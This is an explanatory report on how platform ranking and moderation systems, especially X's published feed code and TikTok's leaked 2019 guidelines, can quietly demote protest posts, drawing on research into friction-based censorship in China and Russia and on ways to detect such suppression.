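# How automated moderation can quietly suppress protest, and how to detect it

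## What demotion is and how ranking systems apply it

Demotion is any action by a platform that reduces the number of people who see a post while leaving it online. Removal is a blunter measure that takes the post down for everyone. A demoted video of a street protest can stay on a social media platform for months, open to anyone who has the link, while the platform shows it to almost nobody. Its author still sees it on their profile page, and a few loyal followers still comment, but it no longer appears in strangers' feeds or in searches for the square where the protest took place.

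Demotion reduces a post's reach, the number of people who see it or views it gets. Reach differs from engagement, which counts likes, comments and shares, and the two don't always rise or fall together. A demoted post that still goes to the author's friends may get many likes per viewer from a very small audience.

Platforms routinely demote posts for reasons few people would object to, such as spam or links to malware. The contested cases concern dissent, meaning lawful expression that opposes a government or other powerful body, including calls to protest and reports of protests. Differential demotion falls more heavily on dissent than on otherwise comparable posts, and outsiders have great trouble seeing it. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a survey of internet censorship, distinguishes hard methods of control, which openly destroy information, from soft ones, which slow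 or divert it. It counts shadow banning as soft, and rates soft methods as fairly cheap to run and hard to detect.

### Two meanings of "shadow ban"

In its older sense, a shadow ban hid everything a user posted from everyone except that user. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) describes the practice on Reddit, where administrators use it extensively. The ban is kept secret so that spammers continue posting unseen instead of opening new accounts.

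People now use "shadow ban" more broadly, for any demotion or hiding that a platform applies without telling the affected user. Zhang and Sastry take a list of four kinds from the researchers Risius and Blasiak. The ghost ban, the only one that fits the older sense, leaves a post visible only to its creator. The others are the search ban, the search-suggestion ban, and "downtiering", which lowers a post's visibility.

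Companies have found that gap convenient. In July 2018 Twitter, now X, published a blog post denying that it shadow banned anyone. The post used the older definition, making content undiscoverable to everyone except its author. It also explained that Twitter ranked tweets and search results, and ranked people it judged to be acting in bad faith lower. After buying the company in 2022, Elon Musk openly acknowledged demotion by announcing a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach" (quoted in Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*). Under the older definition, a user who asks "did you shadow ban me?" may get an honest no and still have lost most of their audience. It is better to ask whether the platform lowered the post's reach, by how much, and whether it told the author.

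Users often guess wrong about whether they are shadow banned. Suchow and colleagues studied a Reddit forum where a bot tells people whether they are. Over a decade, 52,539 users checked 94,173 times, and only 3.4 percent of those checks came from users who were shadow banned. The researchers also surveyed 500 people who had recently checked. The most common reason they gave for their suspicion was less engagement than they expected, which 16 percent mentioned. However, the bot tests for the older kind of total ban, so a user whose posts Reddit had merely ranked low would count as a false alarm. The study is good evidence that disappointing engagement proves little about a total ban, but it doesn't show how many of those users had lost reach in some milder way.

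In August 2026, X started testing a page called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a file of the visibility-limiting labels X has applied to their account and posts. According to Social Media Today, X randomly selected the test group from accounts at least a year old. Users also need ten or more posts in the past month, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. By November, the tool could identify the specific posts that carried such labels, as popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026) reported. Strictly speaking, a demotion that X discloses is no longer a shadow ban, but it reduces the post's reach just as much.

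### How a feed puts posts in order

Most demotion happens inside a ranking system, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. X is an unusually concrete example because it has published much of its code. X, then called Twitter, first released ranking code in March 2023. Musk promised regular updates, but Social Media Today says they never came. In January 2026, X published a new system and Musk promised a release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A release on 13 August 2026 added the numbers the system uses and the visibility filters, and X has kept changing the code since.

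X rebuilds its main feed, "For You", each time a user opens it. The software first gathers candidate posts from two sources, according to the notes to X's May release (X, 2026). One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches the whole platform for posts by strangers. To do this, one part of a model turns the user's past behaviour into a list of numbers, another part does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers match best. A post that this search misses never gets a score, so it can be excluded from strangers' feeds before ranking begins.

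Filters then drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted accounts and, in the August version, anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a model called Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions, such as liking it, replying to it, pressing "not interested" or reporting it to X.

The system then combines those estimates into one number:

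Score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Harmful or unwelcome actions carry negative weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, listed the values in the August code, among them these:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
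| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of actual likes and reports. Readers of the code soon concluded, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the typical report term subtracts less than half of what the typical like term adds (234 ÷ 1,000 = 0.234, against 0.5).

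After computing the sum, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. When one author has several posts among the candidates, X multiplies the score of each post after the first by a factor that decays at a rate of 0.5 to a minimum of 0.25. Another step moves similar posts apart, and a boost lifts some posts by authors with under 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The system then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. Another filter removes any whose safety labels bar them from appearing.

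Platforms tend to change these weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of a release from around the start of December 2026, Mick puts "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, and concludes that the penalty has grown. It has grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to a like, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. One predicted "not interested" outweighed about 86 likes in August and outweighs about 79 now. Any comparison between a summer post and a winter one therefore has to account for the change in formula.

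### The levers

A platform can reduce a post's reach at almost any of these points, and at several outside the feed.

| Lever | What the platform does | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Score multiplier | Multiplies the score by a number below 1 | The post can still appear, but lower down |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Stops offering the post to people who do not follow the author | Followers still get it |
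| Search ban | Leaves the post or account out of search results | The profile page and direct links |
| Search-suggestion ban | Leaves a name or hashtag out of the suggestions a user sees while typing | Anyone who types the full term finds it |
| Hidden replies | Puts a reply at the bottom of a thread or behind an extra click | Readers who scroll or click |
| Blocked hashtag | Shows few or no results for the tag | The posts that carry it |
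| Warning screen | Covers the post until the viewer clicks through | The post behind the screen |
| Sharing prompt | Asks users to confirm, or to read first, before they pass a post on | Sharing, after a pause |

Some platforms bundle several levers into grades, as TikTok has done with its distribution categories. X works largely through labels. Antipov found that posts with a label such as "Spam High Recall" can stay available to the author's followers while X stops recommending them to anyone else. That would account for a common complaint, in which the usual people go on reacting to a post but new viewers suddenly stop arriving. Another label, which bears the name FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. A third, FOSNR_CIVIC_INTEGRITY, can confine a post to its author's own page. (The first letters match Musk's "freedom of speech, not reach".)

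Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post* (2026) reports that none of the labels the Under the Hood tool uses is for political content. However, the tool does have a civic-integrity label, and rules on civic integrity cover political speech because they usually deal with false claims about elections and other public processes.

Zhang and Sastry cite research by Ryan and colleagues, who reported that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ-related hashtags in more than eight languages and suppressed search results for particular hashtags during the George Floyd protests of 2020. In such cases, an observer sees a hashtag with missing results, which a broken counter or search index can also cause.

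Replies matter to dissent because citizens use them to answer officials in public. *Demoted, but not labelled*, Onyx Digital Intelligence's close reading of the August code, found that when X's software classifies a reply as spam, it assigns the reply a ranking score of zero and applies a label. The check for coordinated spam skips replies from accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and their officials. It also skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, but a ministry normally has more. The software can therefore check citizens' replies for coordination in the deeper threads under a ministry's post, while the ministry's own replies are exempt. As safeguards, the system discards findings that rest on a single post and findings against anyone the thread's first author has already answered. However, a campaign in which hundreds of people send a minister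 the same sentence looks much like coordinated spam, and the code does not make clear how the model distinguishes the two.

The same analysis found that in some threads an account with a grey badge or a high reputation score can get the zero without the label. Under the Hood reports labels. If its export contains nothing else, which Onyx Digital Intelligence could not confirm, the file such a user downloads would not show the zero.

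### Classifiers and their thresholds

A label usually starts with a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to belong to a category such as spam or incitement. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform acts on that estimate. Any threshold produces some errors, and lowering it catches more violations but also more posts that broke no rule.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 posts about a protest include 100 that incite violence. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 50 lawful posts. When the company lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier catches 90 and wrongly flags 600. The platform demotes 30 more dangerous posts but also 550 more lawful ones, and most of what it demotes is now lawful. Lawful posts so heavily outnumber the others that even a 6 percent error rate among 9,900 of them produces far more wrong flags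 than the 90 correct ones.

A classifier's recall is the share of real violations it catches, so the name of X's "Spam High Recall" label suggests that X chose to miss little spam even if it mislabeled more legitimate posts. That may be sensible for spam, since a mislabeled post stays up and only loses recommendations. But the mistakes are unlikely to be random, because protest posts share words with incitement ("fight", "take the streets") and habits with spam, such as posting identical slogans from many new accounts. Companies also tend to lower their thresholds for acting on posts in a crisis, as Meta did for some Palestinian content.

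Even at X, outsiders cannot look up most of these cutoffs. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that several severity cutoffs appear in the code only as the placeholder 9.99. X also left out the instructions it gives its language-model classifiers. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* takes its title from the reason given in the code. That reason is sound, since spammers also read public code, but the omissions leave the public able to learn how a label affects a post and very little about why a post receives one.

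### Demotion without a rule against dissent

A ranking system can also push a whole topic down without anyone writing a rule or setting a number for that kind of post.

X says in its notes to the May release that it has removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules from the system, and that a model does "all the heavy lifting" by learning from users' past behavior. Some hand-set numbers remain around the model, including the multipliers above. An example with the August weights and invented probabilities shows how such a system can demote a protest video. The model estimates that a stranger who might see the video has a 4 percent chance of liking it, 0.5 percent of replying, 0.2 percent of copying the link, 0.1 percent of marking it "not interested" and 0.002 percent of reporting it. The positive terms add up to 0.085 and the negative ones to about −0.048, so the score is 0.037.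 If people with similar habits have been dismissing protest videos and the model raises its "not interested" estimate to 0.2 percent, the score falls to −0.006. With that one extra dismissal per thousand viewers, the negative terms outweigh the likes, replies and shares. In this example, nobody at the company made a decision about protest, and searching the code for the word would find nothing.

There is some evidence that political posts fared badly under an earlier ranker. Efstratiou and colleagues compared the ranked feeds of 806 people in the United States in February 2023 with chronological feeds from the same moments. Accounts that posted more political content lost visibility in the ranked feeds. They describe this pattern but do not claim to have isolated the algorithm's effect. The pattern is equally consistent with a ranker that learned to demote political posts and one deliberately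 set to do so.

It is hard to decide between the two from published code, because what the model has learned is stored in its internal numbers. Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that X released a small demonstration model and runs a larger one. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI also doubted that a partial release would bring clarity, because outsiders know little about the part X's Grok model plays in choosing posts.

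Ordinary rules can also affect protest more than other subjects. Somebody reporting live from a march posts every few minutes, and the multiplier for repeated authors lowers the scores of such frequent posts. The release that Mick examined has labels for posts that push people to reply or share. According to X, a labelled post earns no points for the replies or shares it would attract. "Share this before they take it down" is a likely candidate for such a label. Mick also found a 70 percent cut, built but switched off, for strangers' posts that draw more than seven reposts per hundred likes. X calls what this cut measures "negativity". A notice that the march has moved to another bridge could well exceed that ratio, because people repost such notices without liking them. These are one user's readings of new code, and Mick could not confirm that the last switch for the share and reply labels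 is on.

### What a smaller score does to reach

A modest change in a post's score can cause a large change in its reach. In a hypothetical example, a user opens an app that has 500 candidate posts to show, and a protest video ranks 5th with a score of 0.80. The platform multiplies that score by 0.5. Because scores in the middle of the list lie close together, the new score of 0.40 drops the video to 180th. The user looks at 30 posts and closes the app without seeing the video.

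The same multiplier may not stop another user from seeing the video. Suppose the author's sister has a feed with similar competing posts, but the model predicts that she is more likely to engage, so the video scores 2.40. The multiplier halves that to 1.20, still above the 0.80 that was enough for 5th place. She sees the video, comments on it, and tells her brother that everything looks normal. His total reach falls by the number of people for whom the multiplier pushes the video below the point where they stop scrolling, and nobody can work out that number from the multiplier alone.

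A post's position also depends on the other posts in the batch, even though X designed its ranker so that the post's score does not. On the day of a big demonstration, thousands of people post about it. The video can keep its score of 0.80 and still fall to 60th because 55 higher-scoring posts have arrived. To the person who posted it, this looks just like demotion, because the video got many views yesterday and gets hardly any today, with no notice.

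### Four questions

Any claim that a platform has suppressed dissent involves four questions: whether reach fell, whether the platform caused the fall, whether reach fell more for dissent than for comparable posts, and whether anyone intended or ordered it. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Confounders complicate the step from the first question to the third. A confounder is a difference between the compared groups, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. For example, Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility in Twitter's ranked feed than left-leaning ones, but this apparent political favour disappeared when they accounted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Protest posts have their own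 confounders. They more often show blood or police violence, they come in bursts, and many come from new accounts. Comparing them with holiday photographs will show a gap in reach whether or not the platform ranks posts by their politics.

A gap that survives a fair comparison may have any of several causes, which leave different traces. One is state pressure, some of which X now discloses. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that since September 2026, Under the Hood has told users when X reduced the visibility of their posts to comply with local law. Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) adds that Under the Hood names the country that made the request. An informal request that cites no law might never appear there. A company may also reduce the reach of political posts for commercial reasons, because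 users or advertisers find politics tiresome. In that case, posts that praise the government should lose reach too, which an investigator can check.

Classifier error tends to follow words and images, so it should also affect posts that merely resemble protest, such as a film review with "riot" in the title. A technical fault usually affects unrelated subjects at the same time and ends when engineers repair it. Mass reporting, in which opponents of a post organise to complain about it, is harder to judge. According to comments in X's ranking code, a report mainly influences what the system recommends to people with similar behaviour, and it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the reporter's home feed. A crowd that arrives through a link in a chat group should therefore have little effect on ranking. Other platforms, or X's human reviewers, may respond to mass reporting quite differently.

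One cause of demotion can also lead to another. If a government's supporters repeatedly report protest videos they see in their own feeds, a model trained on user behaviour will start to predict reports from similar users and rank such videos lower for that group. The government then gets part of what it wanted without sending the company a request.

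## Why a small loss of visibility can weaken protest

Demoting a post can do harm even though anyone who looks for the post can still find it. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), a doctoral dissertation on China, argued that internet censorship can keep news from spreading even when people could get around it in a few minutes, because most people never take the time. Many observers had thought that censorship so easy to avoid would have little effect.

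Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, divides censorship into three kinds. Fear deters people by threatening to punish them for what they write or read. Friction makes information slower or harder to find without forbidding it, for example by slowing a website or deleting some of the posts on a subject. Flooding crowds out unwanted information with other material. Deliberately demoting dissent is a form of friction, and Roberts's examples include moving pages down in search results.

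In a later book, *Censored* (2018), Roberts compares friction to a tax on information, because it takes people's time and money and annoys them. Suppose it takes ten extra minutes to find an account of a demonstration. An activist who would gladly spend an evening on it hardly notices the delay, but somebody with two minutes to spare at a bus stop reads something else. On most days, most people give politics no more attention than the person at the bus stop does.

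A government has reasons to leave the gap open for the activist. Roberts explained in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that closing the border to information would hurt trade and research, and that officials can't deal with complaints they never hear. The gap also splits the public. In China, the people who get past the barrier tend to be young, educated and able to read English. They read and talk apart from the wider population they would need for a mass movement, and the government can aim its threats at them.

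### What visible censorship provokes

To censor through fear, a government must let people know what is banned, which also reveals what it wants to hide.

In the summer of 2013, Roberts tested how readers react when a post they want to read is missing. She gave 150 students at two Beijing universities a page of links to blog posts on four sensitive subjects, including protests in Hong Kong and against chemical plants, and told them she was recording their browsing. For some students, the first link they clicked on a randomly selected subject led to the error page that Chinese sites show when a post is no longer available. Those students were more likely than the others to pick the same subject next, and they read more posts about it. They were also more inclined to say the government should censor less.

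Two-thirds of the students who were asked about the error page blamed government censorship. The extra interest was strongest among them, and Roberts found no significant effect among students who blamed a technical fault or the blogger. She did not randomly assign those explanations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result still fits the idea that people react to censorship only when they recognise it. If so, demotion is less likely to provoke the same curiosity.

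Writers seemed just as hard to scare. Roberts studied 516 bloggers who had each lost a post to censors, comparing up to five posts from before the deletion with up to five from after it. The share of political content fell by about 1 percent, and the bloggers criticised the government as often as before. However, she had to leave out bloggers whose whole blogs had disappeared, because she couldn't tell who had removed them, so the sample excluded anyone frightened enough to delete their own blog. A test in *Censored* compared pairs of similar users who had written similar posts, where censors had removed only one user's post. The users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship.

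### How little friction it takes

The best-known source of friction in China is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. Users can get past it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes the connection through a computer abroad. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers reported in *Censored*, only 5 percent had ever done so. Most of the others said they didn't know how, saw no reason to, or found it inconvenient, and few mentioned fear. Even among the students in the 2013 experiment, only 8 percent bypassed the firewall often, and most of the rest called it "too annoying".

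Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, estimated the effect of China's firewall on Twitter use by counting posts that carried a location. On a typical day in 2014, about 0.026 percent of internet users in mainland China posted on Twitter. In Hong Kong, where the site was not blocked, the share was 1.7 percent, about 65 times as high. This comparison is rough because few users attach a location and Hong Kong differs from the mainland in other ways, but differences in taste alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

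Slowing a site can work too. After Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, the government let only about a quarter of requests to Gmail through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter to 3 percent in three years. Friction wasn't the only cause. The government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong search page, and some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu. Young users gave Roberts stronger evidence that summer. Most had switched to Chinese email services, and many didn't know the government was causing the delays. Some of the minority who did know put up with the slow service as an act of defiance.

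Russia tried the same method in March 2021, when its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, slowed Twitter on all mobile connections and about half of fixed ones. The regulator accused Twitter of leaving up posts about drugs, suicide and child sexual abuse. Weeks earlier, it had pressed social media companies over posts urging minors to join protests in support of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *Throttling Twitter* (Xue et al., 2021) reports speeds of around 130 to 150 kilobits per second, enough for text but very slow for photographs and video. A protester could still write that the police were beating people but would struggle to share footage of it. Unlike a quiet demotion, this slowdown was announced publicly, so users knew whom to blame.

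Roberts's most direct evidence on protest comes from three sets of events in which censors deleted posts unevenly. Between March 2011 and July 2013, 120 Tibetans set themselves on fire in protest against Chinese rule. Censors removed about 80 percent of the posts about these acts, but they worked more slowly at weekends. Weekend protests set off significantly longer bursts of discussion, even after Roberts controlled for the protester's age, whether they were a monk, and the time since the last such protest. However, people may also have more time to post at weekends, which those controls do not rule out.

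Her second test used two protests in July 2012, one against a copper plant in Shifang and one against a waste-water pipeline in Qidong. Roberts compared cities day by day, adjusting for how much each had posted the day before. Where censors had deleted a larger share of one day's posts, people wrote fewer new ones the next day. Her third test covered 12 websites during the anti-Japanese protests of September 2012. Sites that deleted more had fewer posts and shorter bursts of discussion, but the sample was small and the sites may have differed in other ways. The three tests have different weaknesses but similar results, so together they are more convincing than any one alone.

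### What censors remove and what they add

If friction works by keeping people from learning about a protest, a government should care more about news of gatherings than about insults. King, Pan and Roberts found this pattern in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and later checked which were gone. They then identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and the event behind each.

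During bursts of posts about protests and other events that could bring people together, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than outside bursts. During bursts about government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower than outside bursts. For three events that could bring people together, including protests in Inner Mongolia and the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, censors deleted about 80 percent of both the posts that criticised the state and the posts that supported it. For three policy subjects, such as the one-child policy, they deleted about 10 percent of each. They also heavily censored posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with politics but had sent crowds rushing to the shops.

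*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation with that of Tai, who argued in 2014 that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Protests often involve collective action and also threaten legitimacy, so the two explanations differ less over protest posts than over scandals. When testing a platform, it is better to examine calls to gather and reports of gatherings separately from general complaints about the government, because combining them could hide a large effect in the average.

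Flooding makes protest less visible by adding other posts rather than removing protest posts. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, studied leaked emails from a district propaganda office that contained nearly 44,000 posts written for the government. The writers seldom argued with critics and mostly praised China and its history or changed the subject. The researchers estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year.

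Roberts tested whether repetition spreads official wording by searching the web for 14,500 short passages from Chinese provincial newspapers. When 11 newspapers had printed an article instead of 10, its phrases appeared in about 83 more search results on the blogging site Sina and 21 more on Blogspot, which China blocks. Her estimate for the whole web was only 45 more, less than for Sina alone, so the sizes are unreliable even if the direction is clear. In a ranked feed, flooding can work without the platform's help, because a few hundred cheerful posts can push a protest post down even if its score stays the same.

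### When the barrier goes up overnight

Friction loses much of its advantage when it is sudden. On 29 September 2014, days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram without warning. Hobbs and Roberts counted people who made location-tagged posts from the mainland. The daily average in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53 percent kept posting, which they could only do by evading the firewall. In a day, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

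The new VPN users soon began using sites other than Instagram. Twitter sign-ups from the mainland jumped by more than 600 percent that day, with no such rise in Hong Kong. At first, the newcomers mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users were. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked also gained readers, including pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people who wanted their photographs back came across politics. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people want to see it.

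Half of Instagram's active users did leave, so the block partly succeeded. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when censorship is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and evasion carries little risk of punishment. A crisis can have a similar effect. VPN downloads also rose after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, when people badly wanted news, according to Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

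In ordinary times, removing the barrier to censored sites may change little. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching uncensored sites. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news. The researchers then encouraged some students to visit such sites by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about the news there. Those students kept reading after the payments stopped, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. They had to come across uncensored news before they wanted it, and on social media the ranking system largely determines what people come across.

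### The arithmetic of sharing

Lost readers also cost a post the readers they would have brought. Suppose 100 people see a call to protest, and each viewer leads on average to 0.9 further viewers by sharing it or by reacting in a way that makes the platform show it to others. The first 100 bring 90 more, who bring 81, and so on:

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

If the platform cuts the post's reach at every later step by 25 percent, each viewer brings 0.675 others instead of 0.9. The expected total audience is then 100 ÷ (1 − 0.675), or about 308, which is 69 percent smaller than it would be without the cut.

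The damage depends heavily on how well the post was spreading:

| Further viewers per viewer | Expected total | Total after a 25% cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 308 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 348 | 83% |

When each share of a post leads to more than one further share on average, the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people to reach. Cutting the post's visibility by 25 percent lowers an average of 1.2 to 0.9, so a post that would have spread across the city dies out.

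These calculations assume that every viewer is equally good at spreading the post, that the platform cuts each step by the same proportion, that nobody is counted twice and that sharing can go on indefinitely. Real networks break all four assumptions. People have friends in common, so someone who misses the post from one friend may get it from another, which reduces the loss. Time is also limited. If the march is tomorrow and the post can go through only five rounds of sharing after the first 100 viewers, the totals are about 469 and 279, a loss of 41 percent. However, the calculation does not reduce the first 100 viewers, and a platform may well cut those too.

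Roberts describes a similar process on Chinese social media, where censorship also affects people who do come across a deleted subject. They see few others discussing it and can't tell whether censors removed the posts or nobody cares. They may decide that only a handful of radicals support the protest, and stay at home. A demoted post gives readers the same false impression, because it gets few likes when few people see it and so looks unpopular.

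### From firewalls to feeds

Nearly all this evidence concerns states that block, slow or delete content. King and colleagues did not measure the effect of lower search ranking, and Roberts's protest tests used deletion. Applying their findings to demotion is an inference, although a fairly modest one. Deletion and demotion are very different for a single post, but both mean that fewer people happen upon news of the protest.

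In some respects, demotion should work better than a firewall. Someone who meets a blocked site knows that something is behind the block and can look for a VPN, but nobody can look for a post they never knew existed. A ranked feed also fills the gap with the next post, so users keep their habits and don't notice anything missing, and the conditions for a gateway effect hardly arise. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts said that free-speech laws in many democracies limit fear and friction. But these laws mainly restrain governments, and a company that lowers a post's rank on its own initiative may face few legal limits.

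In other respects, it should work less well, because authors watch their view counts even though readers may notice nothing. An activist with a million followers who complains of a shadow ban can attract more attention than the lost post would have had, even if the complaint is wrong. X discloses visibility labels, which makes such complaints easier to support and removes some of the deniability that friction depends on.

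Demotion on one platform also leaves other routes open. Roberts argues that friction fails when a rival group has the same information and a reason to publish it. Until early 2012, few people in Beijing saw the US embassy's hourly air-pollution readings, because the embassy published them on Twitter, which China's firewall blocked. Then the environmental group Green Beagle began copying them to an unblocked Chinese website. That month, people filed more than 1,500 petitions for better official data. Likewise, a march through a city centre, where thousands of people film it and can post on several apps, is much harder to keep quiet than a lone protest in rural Tibet. Demotion probably does the most damage where one platform dominates and organisers depend on reaching strangers.

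### From reach to turnout

A smaller audience does not necessarily mean fewer protesters. Roberts told Chen that her book measures access to information and that she can't say much about how censorship affects action or opinion.

The best evidence that social media increases participation in street protests comes from Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines the wave of protests over the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. Pavel Durov launched VK, now Russia's largest social network, among his fellow students in St Petersburg, and it spread early to the cities they came from. The researchers compared these cities with the home cities of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later. They didn't just compare cities with many and few VK users, because cities that readily adopt new technology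 might protest more anyway.

*Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia* found that 10 percent more users of the social network VK in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK did not turn people against the government, and if anything it slightly increased support for it. The researchers concluded that the network mainly made it easier for people who were already unhappy to organise. This fits King and colleagues' finding that Chinese censors tolerated complaints but deleted news of gatherings.

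Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election seem at first to suggest that reduced visibility would do little to weaken protest. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual ranking. Over three months, users with the chronological feed saw a markedly different mix of posts and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions again changed little.

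These experiments tested something different from the demotion of a protest, so they don't prove that ranking hardly matters. They measured how people felt about parties and issues, whereas a call to protest mostly tells people who already agree when and where to gather. The drop in news knowledge is therefore the most relevant result. The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends kept their normal ones. A participant who missed an announcement could still hear about it from a friend, and other people kept sharing it. When a platform demotes a post for everyone, the friend may miss it too.

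The Russian study measures effects on whole cities, but it compares cities with more and fewer VK users. People who aren't on VK miss its group chats and event pages as well as its feed, so we can't use the study's 19 percent figure to estimate the effect of a 25 percent cut in reach. Together, the studies suggest that demotion is more likely to keep sympathisers from turning up than to change anyone's mind. How many it keeps away probably depends on how else they could have heard about the protest.

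## Finding written rules that limit protest content

A written instruction to moderators to limit protest content is the most direct evidence of intent an outsider is likely to get, because someone at the company chose the wording before a given video was uploaded. View counts can show that a protest video failed to spread, but not that anyone at the platform intended this. The instruction also tends to specify a method, such as excluding videos from recommendations, so an investigator knows what evidence to look for.

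Such instructions mostly reach the public through leaks, and a leaked file may be a forgery, a draft or a rule the company has since dropped. Before relying on one, an investigator should find out who wrote it, when and in which countries it applied, whether moderators followed it, and what the company confirms. As with shadow bans, a company can answer a loosely worded question with a denial that is true but uninformative, so it is better to quote the exact name of the category and ask what it does.

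### TikTok's rules of 2019

In September 2019, the Guardian published extracts from internal guidelines that required moderators at TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to act against videos on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. In most cases they were to leave the video online but limit its visibility, according to Engadget's *TikTok reportedly censored videos critical of the Chinese government* (2019). TechSpot's *Documents reveal TikTok censored numerous videos for the Chinese Government* calls the category "visible to self", which amounts to a ghost ban.

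Two months later, the German news site Netzpolitik described several versions of the rules, which its reporters had seen while working with a source at TikTok. Reuter and Köver, in *Cheerfulness and censorship*, set out the levels of distribution that moderators could assign:

| Level | Effect on the video |
|---|---|
| Featured | The marketing department promotes it |
| General | Normal distribution, though a "risk" tag can limit it in certain countries |
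| Not recommend | Stays out of the "For You" feed, but users can share it from the profile |
| Not for feed | Stays out of "For You" and does worse in search |
| Visible to self | Only the author can see it |
| Deletion | TikTok takes it down |

As on X, "For You" is the main feed, so a video outside it has lost its best route to strangers.

Netzpolitik also published a transcript, *Auszug aus den Moderationskriterien von TikTok* ("excerpt from TikTok's moderation criteria"), which puts older and newer rules side by side. These are the entries that bear most on protest:

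| Subject | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | "Protests, riots, marches, secession movements": not recommend | Conflicts that have caused or might cause severe real-world harm, including violent conflict: not for feed. Public assemblies without violence: allowed |
| Criticism or mockery of political figures, the police or the military | Not recommend | Rule dropped |
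| Police at work | Arrests, other police action without weapons or violence, and filming inside a police station: not recommend | Police action without weapons or violence, and filming inside a station or jail: not for feed |

The older rule is about as clear as written evidence of limits on protest content gets, because it covered marches whether or not anyone broke the law. The newer rule is narrower because it exempts peaceful assemblies, but harsher because it gives videos of violent conflict the label that also makes them harder to find in search.

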